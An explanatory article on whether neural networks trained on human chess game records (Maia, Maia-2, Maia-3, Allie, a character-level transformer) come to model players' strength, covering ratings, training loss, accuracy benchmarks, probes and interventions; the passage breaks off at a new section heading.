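# Models of human players in networks trained on chess and other game records

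## Game records, ratings and what it means to model a player

A move-prediction network is a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers) that outputs the moves a person is likely to make in a position. Researchers train such networks on large archives of games between people, mostly chess but also Go, the negotiation game Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi. The network receives only positions and moves, sometimes with a few numbers about the players. But players differ in strength, run short of time and have favourite openings, and a network that predicts their moves well may come to contain information about all of this.

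It matters outside games whether networks trained only on chess games model the players, because some proposals for safe AI depend on systems that have not learned about people. One way to build such a system might be to train it only on a narrow technical field, and chess is about as narrow and technical as a field gets. If these networks still model the players, restricting training to a narrow field is not enough to keep a system from learning about people. Whether they do depends on what "model" means, and explaining that requires some background on the data and the training.

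### What a game record contains

Much of the chess research draws on the public archive of Lichess, a free chess website. By the end of June 2026, the archive held 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess, the earliest from January 2013. Each game is stored as plain text, with labelled lines for the players' names and ratings, the result, the opening, the time limit and how the game ended, followed by the moves in order. Records since April 2017 also show the time left on the player's clock for each move. About 6% of the games include evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine, meaning a program built to play as well as possible.

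The site shows a sample in which Abbot, rated 2100, plays White against Costello, rated 2000. These are the last four moves by each side. The clock columns give the seconds left after each move, and the evaluations give White's advantage in pawns, so a negative number favours Black.

| Move | White | Clock | Evaluation | Black | Clock | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bg5 | 18 | −0.44 | Qc7 | 23 | −0.12 |
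| 11 | Nbd2 | 14 | −3.15 | h6 | 23 | −2.99 |
| 12 | Bh4 | 11 | −3.00 | Ba6 | 23 | −0.12 |
| 13 | b3 | 2 | −4.14 | Nf4 | 21 | −2.73 |

White's eleventh move took four seconds and worsened White's evaluation by about three pawns. One move later, Black played Ba6 and lost nearly all of that gain. White then spent nine of the eleven remaining seconds on b3, a worse mistake than the first, before running out of time and losing. The sample seems to be more an illustration than a faithful record, because its header allows each player five minutes but the clocks start at thirty seconds. Chess players call a move like b3 a blunder, meaning that it sharply lowers the mover's chance of winning, though studies differ on how sharp the drop must be.

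Some games in the Lichess archive are not between two people. Lichess labels accounts run by programs so that researchers can filter them out, and it reports that some players could play rated games against themselves before March 2016 and again in June 2020. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used the archive to train a chess network called Maia. They judged that, because of the site's measures against cheating, almost all the games in the archive are genuine human games.

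### Ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. A win scores 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, so the expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. For a player with rating Ra who meets an opponent with rating Rb, it is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When a player rated 1700 meets one rated 1500, the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((1500 − 1700)/400)), or about 0.76. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 76 points and the weaker player 24. The formula doesn't specify how many of those points come from draws. For a 100-point gap, like the one between Abbot and Costello, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.64.

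The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table instead. Its regulations (FIDE, 2023) give the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.76 for a gap of 198 to 206 points and 0.64 for a gap of 99 to 106 points. An older chapter of its handbook, *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives the formula as a close approximation to the table. After each game, FIDE multiplies the difference between the actual and expected scores by a constant, which is 20 for an established adult player below 2400, and adds the product to the player's rating. A player rated 2100 loses about 13 points (20 × 0.64) after a loss to a player rated 2000, and about 3 after a draw.

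Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. Players have a separate rating for each speed of play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report a mean rating of 1525 on the site, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Rating gaps are meaningful only within one pool of players, so a 1500 on Lichess is not equivalent to a 1500 from the federation.

Ratings are calculated only from game results, not from the moves, so two players can both be rated 1500 even if one plays openings well and endgames badly and the other does the reverse. A rating is therefore a limited description of how someone plays, and anything else the record shows about the player has to come from the moves and clock times.

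### How a network learns to predict moves

A policy network takes a game position and gives a probability to each possible move. In a recent design described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the network receives twelve digits for each of the 64 squares, one for each kind of piece on each side. A 1 marks the piece on that square, if any, and the other digits are zero. The network also receives the seven preceding positions in this form. It computes a 64 by 64 grid of scores, one for each pair of starting and destination squares, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. A second output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The version that predicts human moves also takes both players' ratings, so it can make different predictions for beginners and masters in the same position.

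Training begins with arbitrary values for the network's adjustable numbers. The procedure gives the network a position from a real game and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move the person played. For b3, White's thirteenth move in the sample, the penalty would be 0.51 if the network had given the move a probability of 0.60, 2.30 at 0.10, and 4.61 at 0.01. The procedure then adjusts every number slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used 12 million games for each of their networks. The penalty does not depend on the quality of the move, so a low probability for b3 produces a high penalty even though b3 was a dreadful move.

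Because the penalty is logarithmic, its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that in some position 60% of people castle and 40% push a pawn. A network that outputs 0.60 and 0.40 has an average penalty of 0.67. One that outputs 0.90 and 0.10 has an average penalty of 0.98, even though both networks give castling the highest probability.

The same arithmetic explains why a network trained this way might come to represent information about players. Say half the people who reach a position are weak and half are strong, and the weak ones grab a pawn 80% of the time while the strong ones do so only 10% of the time. A network with no information about strength does best by giving the capture a probability of 0.45, for an average penalty of 0.69. A network that can tell the two groups apart can reduce the average to 0.41. If earlier moves in the game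 reveal the player's level, training pushes the network towards using them, even without an explicit objective to estimate strength, provided the network is large enough and the pattern common enough to be worth the capacity. Experiments are needed to determine how far real networks do this.

### Self-play and tree search

The strongest engines of this kind instead learn through self-play, in which a program starts with nearly random moves and learns from games against itself. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without learning from human games.

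AlphaZero combines its network with tree search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. Suppose a queen can capture a pawn guarded by a bishop. A program that looks only one move ahead counts a pawn won, but one that looks two moves ahead finds that the bishop will take the queen, and rejects the capture. A search repeats this along many branches, scores the positions at the ends and carries the scores back to the start, assuming each side picks its best move. Older engines search very large numbers of positions fast, while AlphaZero searches far fewer and relies on its network to pick out promising branches and score the positions it reaches.

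During self-play, the network learns to predict how the search divided its effort among the candidate moves, so it gradually learns to produce similar results without searching. The same network design can also be trained on human moves, which allows a clean comparison between the two targets. Monroe and colleagues trained one design both on moves from human games and on the output of engine search for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero.

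### Scoring the predictions

Researchers usually evaluate networks that predict human moves by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the network's most probable move is the one the person played. The positions must come from held-out games, which are excluded from training, because the network could otherwise score well by memorizing moves.

Perfect accuracy is unattainable. In a position where 60% of people castle, a network with exactly the right probabilities still matches only 60% of the moves unless something else in its input distinguishes the players who castle from those who don't. The best published results are close to that level. Monroe and colleagues reached 57.1%, against 55.9% for the best earlier system on the same positions.

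A low-looking score may therefore be a good one, but a program can also get a fair score without modelling people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to various search depths and found that it chose the human move in 33 to 41% of positions. Stockfish is designed only to find good moves. It matches people because they often play good moves too, and because many positions, such as those where a player must recapture a piece, leave little choice. A network shows evidence of modelling people when it predicts human moves, especially mistakes, better than such a baseline does.

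Scores also depend on which positions are included. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with less than thirty seconds left. The test set that Monroe and colleagues used leaves out the first ten moves of each game and everything after a player's clock first falls below thirty seconds. Both choices are sensible, but percentages from the two sets aren't directly comparable. Accuracy registers only the network's top choice, so it is the same whether the network gives castling a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Cross-entropy loss on held-out games reflects that difference.

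### Probes and interventions

Scores on held-out games measure only a network's outputs. To find out what information the network holds, researchers have to examine its internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists as its input. To look for playing strength, a researcher would run a network on many games, store its internal state at a chosen stage for each position, and fit a weighted sum of the stored numbers to separate players rated above 1800 from those rated below. If the weighted sum also classifies players in new games correctly, the states carry information about strength. Monroe and colleagues recount that McGrath and colleagues used linear probes in 2022 to identify chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned.

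A successful probe can mislead in two ways. The information may already be easy to read from the input, without any processing by the network. Researchers usually check for this by fitting the same probe to the raw input, or to the states of an untrained network, and comparing the results. The network may also encode the player's strength without using it in any prediction, and even an accurate probe cannot show whether the information is used.

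Interventions, in which the researcher changes the network's internal states and observes the output, address the second worry. In the strength example, the probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and the researcher can push the states along it towards "strong" without changing the position on the board. If the network then gives less probability to the pawn-grab that weak players favour and more to the quiet move that strong players choose, the information about strength affects its predictions. As a control, the researcher also pushes the states equally far in a random direction, since any large disturbance will change the output somehow.

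### Three senses of "player model"

People who ask whether a chess network models its players may have in mind any of three things, and these come apart.

In the weakest sense, a network is a *predictive player model* if it accurately predicts what players do in held-out data, regardless of how it works internally. A table listing how often Lichess players chose each move in common opening positions would also qualify, though we would not say that it understands people. The table can only make predictions for positions it has counts for, whereas a network has to generalise to positions that nobody has reached before. This makes it more likely that the network is doing something beyond tabulating moves, but good predictions alone do not show what.

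A network has an *internal player representation* if its states hold information about the player and that information affects its predictions. The test used here is a probe together with an intervention, for the reasons above. If researchers supply the ratings as input, finding them in the network's states is unsurprising. It is more informative to find a latent variable, a quantity that is absent from the input but helps to explain it, such as a player's strength when the network receives only the moves.

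In the strongest sense, modeling a player means *player simulation*, a computation that reproduces the player's knowledge and reasoning as well as the resulting move. In the b3 example, suppose White overlooked a reply. A network might predict b3 because players of this strength often make such errors in positions of this type. It would then be forecasting the oversight from outside, as an experienced coach does. Alternatively, it might be simulating White, in which case its computation would include roughly the considerations White weighed and leave out the same reply.

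To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare the information inside the network with what the player knew. If a probe finds that the network's states encode the refutation of b3 even while it predicts b3, the network has information that the player lacked at that moment, and forecasting from outside is the more likely explanation. If the probe finds no sign of the refutation, the result is consistent with simulation, but equally consistent with ignorance, since a weak network may miss the reply for reasons unrelated to White's. This test is much less decisive than the other two. The record contains only what the player did and how long it took, so researchers have to guess the player's reasoning. To support a claim of simulation, they would need to find further agreement, for instance that the network and the player fail on the same positions and succeed on the same near-variants of them.

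A faithful simulation would predict well, while good prediction requires no simulation. An internal representation of strength is compatible with either.

### Human-free and domain-restricted training

Human-free training is easily confused with domain-restricted training, but the two have different consequences. Human-free training uses no data that people produced, beyond the rules of the task, while domain-restricted training uses data from only one field, whoever produced it.

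A chess engine that learns purely by self-play is both human-free and domain-restricted. Maia is only domain-restricted, since it was trained entirely on human chess games. A language model that learns from web pages is neither, and a program that learned a wide range of unrelated tasks through self-play would be human-free but not domain-restricted. The difference matters to anyone who wants a system that has not learned about people, because human-free training removes the players from the data, while domain restriction removes nearly every topic on which people reveal themselves in words but keeps whatever their choices within the field reveal about them.

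Some data sets combine human and engine contributions. Lichess also publishes 394,669,566 chess positions with Stockfish evaluations, which users' browsers computed during sessions on the site's analysis board. Many of the positions are there because somebody reached them in a game or wanted to study them. Training a network on this file would therefore not be strictly human-free, even though none of its targets would be human moves.

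## Predicting the move a player of a given rating will make

Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, so websites weaken them to make them enjoyable opponents, usually by limiting how far ahead they search. In 2020 Lichess offered a computer opponent at eight strengths, all produced this way. This method can produce an engine that loses half its games to 1100-rated players without using any human data, but the engine predicts those players' moves badly.

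### Weakened engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well fifteen versions of Stockfish, limited to search depths from 1 to 15, predicted the moves of players at nine rating levels. Every version did better the stronger the players were. At depth 15, Stockfish matched the moves of 1900-rated players about 5 percentage points more often than those of 1100-rated players. The deeper versions were also better predictors at almost every level. Limiting Stockfish's search depth therefore didn't make it more like a weak human, and the best version for predicting a beginner's next move is the strongest one available, even though it plays far better than the beginner.

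A likely reason is that a depth limit hides everything beyond a certain distance and leaves everything nearer intact, which doesn't match the weaknesses of human players. An engine that looks three moves ahead will hardly ever leave its queen where a pawn can take it, as beginners often do, but it also lacks the long-term plans that a beginner may have copied from a book.

A different way to weaken an engine such as Leela is to stop its self-play training early. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight versions of Leela from different stages of training. The strong ones predicted human moves better than any version of Stockfish did, with a best score of 46%, but none of them suited a particular level of player. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Apparently, the weaknesses of a partly trained engine don't correspond to those of human players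 at any level.

### Nine networks for nine ratings

Maia uses the design of Leela's network but is trained on human games instead of self-play games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted games into nine bands of 100 rating points, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900, and used only games in which both players fell in the same band. They trained one network per band, on games drawn evenly from 2017, 2018 and 2019. They left out the fastest games, in which each player has a minute or less, and cut off the remaining games once either player had under 30 seconds left. They tested on about 500,000 positions per band from games played in December 2019, which they had kept out of training.

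Each network predicted best near the level it had learned from. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8% accuracy, on players in the 1200s, and the 1900 network at 52.9%, on players in its own rating band. Accuracy fell smoothly on both sides of the peak. Even in the worst mismatch, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, accuracy was 46%, which matched the best result of either engine at any level. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in positions with one obvious move as in positions with several good ones, so it does not come from easy recaptures. The lead persisted when the human move was a mistake.

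The Maia networks also chose more similar moves than their ratings might suggest. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, and networks two rating bands apart did so in 77 to 79%. No Maia network agreed that often with an engine. Most of what Maia learned therefore seems to be common to club players in general, and the rest depends on rating.

Maia chooses its moves without tree search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it examine ten continuations first, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and examining more of them made no further difference. A search overrules the network's first choice when it finds a strong reply, and people in online games often play the move anyway. (Searches that stay close to the human move probabilities can help a little, as later work found.)

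### One network for all ratings

Because the nine networks were trained separately, chance differences in training can make networks for nearby ratings disagree. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a puzzle rated 1500 with a checkmate in one move. The network for 1100-rated players finds the mate, but the network for 1700-rated players misses it. The predictions would be misleading as a picture of how players improve, since they suggest that players get worse at finding this mate as their ratings rise.

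Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with a single one, which has 23 million parameters, against about 92 million in the nine together. It takes the players' ratings as part of its input, a method called rating conditioning. It sorts ratings into eleven bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a skill embedding, a list of 128 numbers, for each band. It uses one embedding for the player to move and another for the opponent.

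The embeddings enter through attention, the central operation in a type of network called a transformer. The early layers of Maia-2 convert the board into a few feature maps, which are grids that each register some learned aspect of the position. For each map the network then computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It scores every query against every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. Maia-2 adds a rating term to each query before the scoring:

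Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W

Here e_a and e_o are the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W is a learned matrix that converts the result to the length of a query. Changing the rating changes the attention weights, so a map that registers long-range threats could count for a lot at 1900 and little at 1100, even though the same maps enter the attention layers at both ratings.

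Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 only on rapid games, where each player has roughly ten minutes, because Lichess ratings for different speeds are not interchangeable. They scanned 5.1 billion games and kept 169 million. They capped the number of games for each pairing of rating bands to give more weight to the rare games between players with unequal ratings, which the 2020 study had ignored.

Maia-2 reached 53.25% accuracy on the test positions, almost two percentage points more than the best single Maia network. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because in practice people would use different Maia networks for players of different levels. Choosing the best of the three tested Maia networks for each group of players gives an average of 52.4%, which reduces the gain to about 0.8 points.

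The larger improvement was in coherence, meaning that predictions change in an orderly way as the rating input rises. Tang and colleagues call a network's predictions for a position monotonic if the probability of the best move rises with every step in rating. Maia-2's predictions were monotonic in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the nine networks. Even a tiny dip between two neighbouring levels is enough to fail this test. A looser measure counts positions in which the prediction switches once from a worse move to the best one and stays there, which happened in about 22% of positions for Maia-2 and 17% for the nine networks. In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the mating move rises steadily from 0.22 at 1100 to 0.45 at 1900.

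Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's top choice in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. The 1100 and 1900 Maia networks had predicted different moves in 35% of positions. The two studies used different positions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the differences among the nine Maia networks came from noise rather than skill.

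Coherent predictions can still be inaccurate. If real players sometimes get worse at some kinds of position before they get better, a faithful model should show the dip. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, and designed Maia-2 to encourage coherence without forcing it. They also say that the model captures how people improve, but the data don't establish this, because the 1300-rated and 1500-rated players in the archive are mostly different people. Maia-2 shows how the moves of these groups differ, but an individual who climbs from 1300 to 1500 may change in a different way.

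### Maia-3

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on their Chessformer design, is also a transformer, but it applies attention to the 64 squares of the board instead of to feature maps. Attention alone does not account for where the squares are, so the network adds a learned number to the score of every pair of squares. These numbers depend on the arrangement of the pieces, so for a rook's square they can favour squares a rook's move away, however distant. In a test with small networks of about 5 million parameters, this raised accuracy from 54.7% to 55.4%.

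The ratings enter in a simpler way than in Maia-2. The network learns just two embeddings, a weak one that stands for a rating of 0 and a strong one that stands for 5000, far above any human. For a player rated k it mixes them:

e_k = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A rating of 1500 gives 0.7 of the weak embedding and 0.3 of the strong one, while 2000 gives 0.6 and 0.4. The network attaches the mixtures for both players to each of the 64 squares. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes this as movement along a single straight line in the network's internal space, with every learned weight held fixed. Tang and colleagues had chosen separate bands because play does not change in proportion to rating, but the later layers can still respond unevenly to a straight-line input. The straight line also lets the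 network take any rating, such as 1537, and carry over what it learns from players at 1500 to players at 1600.

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on blitz games, which usually give each player three to five minutes, from January 2023 to July 2025. They resampled the games so that all levels from below 600 to above 2600 counted equally. The largest version, with 79 million parameters, reached the 57.1% mentioned earlier. *Matilda* (2026), on combining engines with models of human play, calls it the most accurate current predictor of human moves. It also names a counterpart in Go, a version of the engine KataGo that predicts moves for a given strength and historical era.

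### Scores on a shared test set

That figure can be compared with earlier ones because Monroe and colleagues used a test set that others had used. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built it for *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) from blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. They used it to evaluate Allie, a transformer that takes the whole game as a sequence of moves. The set contains 884,049 positions, and the margin of error on each score is about 0.1 points.

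| System | Adjustable numbers | Tree search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest of the nine networks | 92 million | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | no | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | no | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | no | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | no | 57.1% |

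Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, ran the released Maia-3 on this test data and also obtained 57.1%, so the top result has been checked independently. Some of the other rows need more care, including the one for GPT-3.5, a general language model that received the game as ordinary chess notation. Zhang and colleagues include it for context only, since it was not designed for chess and may have been trained on far more games than the others.

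The table may also understate the accuracy of the two older systems. Maia-2 was trained on rapid games, so a blitz rating slightly misstates the player's strength on the scale it learned. Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia as receiving only the current position, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also gave it the preceding twelve single moves and found that these added about 3 percentage points. If the comparison withheld those moves, 51.6% is too low.

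Scores from other test sets can't go into the table, because a score depends heavily on the positions tested. Dziwniel and Lu tested on games from May 2026 and kept the moves that players made in a hurry. Their network, which receives the clock times, scored 55% on positions where the player had more than half the time left and 59% where less than a twentieth remained. Hurried moves come mostly late in the game, when players often have fewer sensible options. Removing these moves, as the Maia studies did, makes the test harder.

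The 53.25% for Maia-2 is an average that weights three groups of players equally, although the strongest group supplies only 8,181 of the 106,740 positions. Weighting by the number of positions gives 52.8%.

Some papers report improvement over a baseline instead of the share of moves matched. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, report a 25% improvement over Maia using hand-written descriptions of textbook strategies. But they concentrate on the openings of rapid games between intermediate players, whereas the Maia tests discard the first moves of every game. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which predicts moves from the frequencies of short move sequences at each skill level, reports a gain of up to 39.1% over its own benchmark.

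### Why accuracy stays well below 100%

A model's highest possible accuracy is the probability of the most common move among players who fit its input, averaged over all positions. In the earlier example, where 60% of players castle, the maximum is 60%.

The 60% castling rate could arise in two ways. Six in ten players might always castle and the rest never, in which case a predictor given the player's identity could be right every time. Or each player might castle 60% of the time, in which case the player's identity wouldn't help. The archive rarely shows which is true, because most positions past the opening occur only once.

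Moves seem to vary both within a single player and between players of the same rating. Tang and colleagues point out that even one player won't always make the same choice in the same position. *Matilda* reports that training Maia further on one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, provided that person had played at least 5,000 games. Some of the apparent randomness among 1500-rated players is therefore a stable difference between individuals, which a network given only ratings has to treat as chance.

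Monroe and colleagues argue that the limit also depends on the level of play. They distinguish uncertainty that no model could remove from uncertainty that a better model would. On their account, weak players' moves are unsophisticated and inconsistent, so there is little left to learn about them, and accuracy levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent but harder to follow. The evidence is that a larger network helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones, and that Maia-3's lead over the best earlier network without search grew to as much as 5 points at very high ratings.

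This is good evidence that larger networks of the same kind will predict weak players' moves only slightly better. New inputs can still improve accuracy, so the evidence doesn't establish a ceiling for weak players in general. Earlier board positions helped Maia-3 most at low ratings. When Dziwniel and Lu gave a network the clock times, its accuracy rose by 0.7 points overall and 2.5 points in severe time trouble. Nobody has measured the ceiling directly, which would require the same people to face the same positions many times without remembering them.

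Only part of a model's accuracy in predicting moves comes from modelling people. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the best version of Leela matched 44.5% of players' moves without training on human games, compared with 53.25% for Maia-2. The evidence that Maia-2 models people is this roughly nine-point difference and the way its accuracy rises and falls with the players' rating.

### What the top choice hides

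Accuracy depends only on the move a network rates most likely, so Tang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely moves that would be as hard to predict. It fell from 4.67 for the best Maia network to 4.07 for Maia-2, which means that the probability the network typically gave to the move the person played rose from about 0.21 to 0.25. Some of that improvement doesn't affect accuracy, which stays the same when the move played rises from third to second in the network's ranking.

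Move-matching accuracy also barely reflects rare blunders. Zhang and colleagues let Allie play blitz on Lichess, with its rating input set to the opponent's level. Without search, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves in the offline test, but against opponents rated about 2500 it performed like a player rated about 2136. A version that searched longer on moves where a human was predicted to think longer matched 55.9%, only 0.2 percentage points more, but performed at 2528, almost 400 rating points higher. A program that blunders on one extra move in a hundred loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, but it has a 33% chance of making at least one such blunder in a 40-move game, and one is usually enough to lose to a grandmaster.

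Dziwniel and Lu found a mismatch in the opposite direction. They trained a second network without access to the clock and sampled moves from its probabilities. People play worst when they are nearly out of time, and in those positions they blundered 11.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for this network. Its overall accuracy was still only 0.7 points below that of the network with the clock. The Maia studies could not have revealed this kind of error because their filters remove most hurried moves from both training and testing.

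### A model of a population

A network set to predict the moves of an 1100-rated player may still represent facts about the board that such a player would miss. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on Maia-2, using more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. They trained linear probes to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a given piece is under threat, from the network's internal states. The probes were right about 96% of the time at every rating setting, and a probe fitted at one setting also worked at the others.

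Next they retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which converts the internal states into move probabilities. With the rating input still below 1200, the share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The internal states evidently already contained the information needed to choose the best move, but Maia-2 did not use it at the low rating setting.

The result is partly to be expected. Maia-2's early layers process the board before any rating enters, so basic facts about the position are present at every rating setting unless later layers erase them. Jiao and colleagues also studied only positions that the network handles correctly at high ratings. Tang and colleagues had probed Maia-2's states for simple facts, such as whether the player to move has two bishops, and for Stockfish's evaluation of the position. The simple facts were about equally easy to recover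 at every rating setting, but the evaluation became easier to recover as the rating increased. So the rating may well affect how the network evaluates a position. Still, Jiao and colleagues' experiment counts against taking "plays like an 1100" too literally, because a beginner who blunders has often overlooked the threat, while Maia-2 can predict the same blunder even when its states encode the threat.

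The move-matching results strongly support a narrower claim, that the Maia networks and Allie are predictive player models, in the sense defined earlier, of a population. They predict people's choices in games they were not trained on better than engines that merely play good chess, and in the Maia tests this held even for mistakes. Given a position and a rating of 1500, such a network estimates how often 1500-rated players on one website choose each possible move, mostly in games at one speed and with time left on their clocks. Two players with the same rating who reach the same position get the same forecast, except that Maia-3 and Allie also receive the earlier moves, which can change the forecast if they reveal a difference between the players.

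## Skill the network infers without being told

Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie all receive the players' ratings. A network trained on moves alone need not predict an average player's move at every turn, because the moves someone has already made are evidence of strength. As the pawn-grab example showed, a network gets a lower penalty in training if it can tell weak players from strong ones.

### Why training favours estimating strength

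Suppose the players in an archive fall into a few skill levels, and let s stand for a player's level. Then the probability of the next move, given the moves so far, is

p(move | history) = Σ_s p(s | history) × p(move | s, history)

For each level, the formula multiplies the probability that the player belongs to that level, given the game so far, by the probability that someone of that level would make the move in this position. It then adds up the products. The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for any archive and any division into levels.

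After each move, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, updates the estimate of the level:

p(s | history, move) = p(s | history) × p(move | s, history) / p(move | history)

Suppose novices and experts are equally common, and that in a certain position 10% of novices and 60% of experts retreat a bishop. With no information about the player, the best prediction for the retreat is 0.35. If the player retreats, the probability that they are an expert rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.35, or about 0.86. In a later position, 20% of novices and 70% of experts sacrifice a pawn, and within each group this choice is independent of the earlier one. A network that ignores the retreat predicts the sacrifice at 0.45. A network that uses it predicts 0.14 × 0.2 + 0.86 × 0.7, or about 0.63, which is the true frequency among players who retreated. For those players,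 the second network's average log loss is 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the first.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The retreat is six times as common among experts, so it turns odds of 1 to 1 that the player is an expert into 6 to 1. The sacrifice then multiplies them by 3.5, to 21 to 1. Most real moves shift the odds much less. If strong players choose a move 55% of the time and weak players 50%, seeing it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and it takes twenty such moves to reach 6.7 to 1. An estimate from a single game therefore starts out uncertain and may remain so to the end. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes an earlier program, trained specifically to estimate strength, that needed 15 games of Go or 26 of chess to identify a player's rank with over 80% accuracy.

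Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan did this calculation explicitly in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, inferring the skill of chess players across a wide range of federation ratings from their moves instead of their results. A move-prediction network contains no such procedure unless training produces one, and the formula only specifies what its outputs should be. In principle, a network could learn directly that pawn sacrifices are more common after bishop retreats, without representing strength internally. But with a thousand revealing early choices and a thousand later ones, it would have to learn a million pairs, whereas a running estimate of strength needs only one link for each choice, or two thousand in all.

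There is evidence from artificial data that networks estimate the hidden state of the process that generates a sequence. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports experiments on sequences from simple processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would assign probabilities to the hidden states, and a linear fit recovered those probabilities from the trained transformer's internal states. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network predicting the next word of a text can similarly infer and represent properties of the person likely to have written it.

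### A language model trained on chess moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for an estimate of player skill in two transformers, the kind of network used in language models, trained on human chess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. They learned from 16 million Lichess games, written as plain move text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and read one character at a time. They were trained only to predict the next character and received no ratings, no picture of the board and no rules.

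The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. In a random sample of 100 of the games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating memorized games.

A network needs to track the board to judge strength from the moves in any depth, because whether a bishop retreat is wise depends on where the other pieces stand. Karvonen fitted a linear probe for each of the 64 squares to read which piece, if any, stood there. On 10,000 games kept out of training, the probes were right for 99.6% of squares in the larger network, compared with 74.7% when fitted to an untrained network with random values. In an intervention test, Karvonen deleted a piece from the network's internal states by subtracting the probe's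 direction for that piece, and left the move text unchanged. The network's moves were then legal on the altered board 92% of the time, up from about 41% without the deletion.

### Reading strength from the internal states

Karvonen first fitted a probe to estimate White's Elo rating from the states of the network, which had never received a rating, between turns 25 and 35. The probe's average error was 150 points, only 65 points lower than the 215 for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

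Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900. Guessing 1725 for every player in that range would never be wrong by more than 175 points. The regression was therefore a poor test, because even a useless estimator has a fairly small error when the true ratings are close together. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (Omori and Tadepalli, 2024) reports an average error of 182 points for a network trained specifically to estimate ratings, which was also given the clock times. This doesn't show that the network is a worse estimator than Karvonen's probe, since the spread of ratings may differ between the two sets of games.

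Karvonen then dropped the middle of the range and asked a probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050.

| Network | Trained | Randomly initialised |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

A probe on the untrained control network reaches about 70% accuracy, presumably because the network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, which contains crude signs of strength. Training adds 21 points in the larger network and cuts the share of misclassified players from 31% to under 10%. This is good evidence that training made information about strength easier to read, but it doesn't show whether the network can distinguish a 1700 from a 1900, because the test left such players out.

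The accuracy of the probes for strength peaked at the last layer, while that of the probes for the board peaked earlier, at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and layer 12 of the 16-layer one. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some candidate moves in parallel with an estimate of strength, which then influences the choice among the candidates in the final layers. This hypothesis would fit the mixture formula well. However, the position of the peak is weak evidence for it, because the probes on the untrained networks also improved with depth, which Karvonen could not explain.

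### Information a network holds without using it

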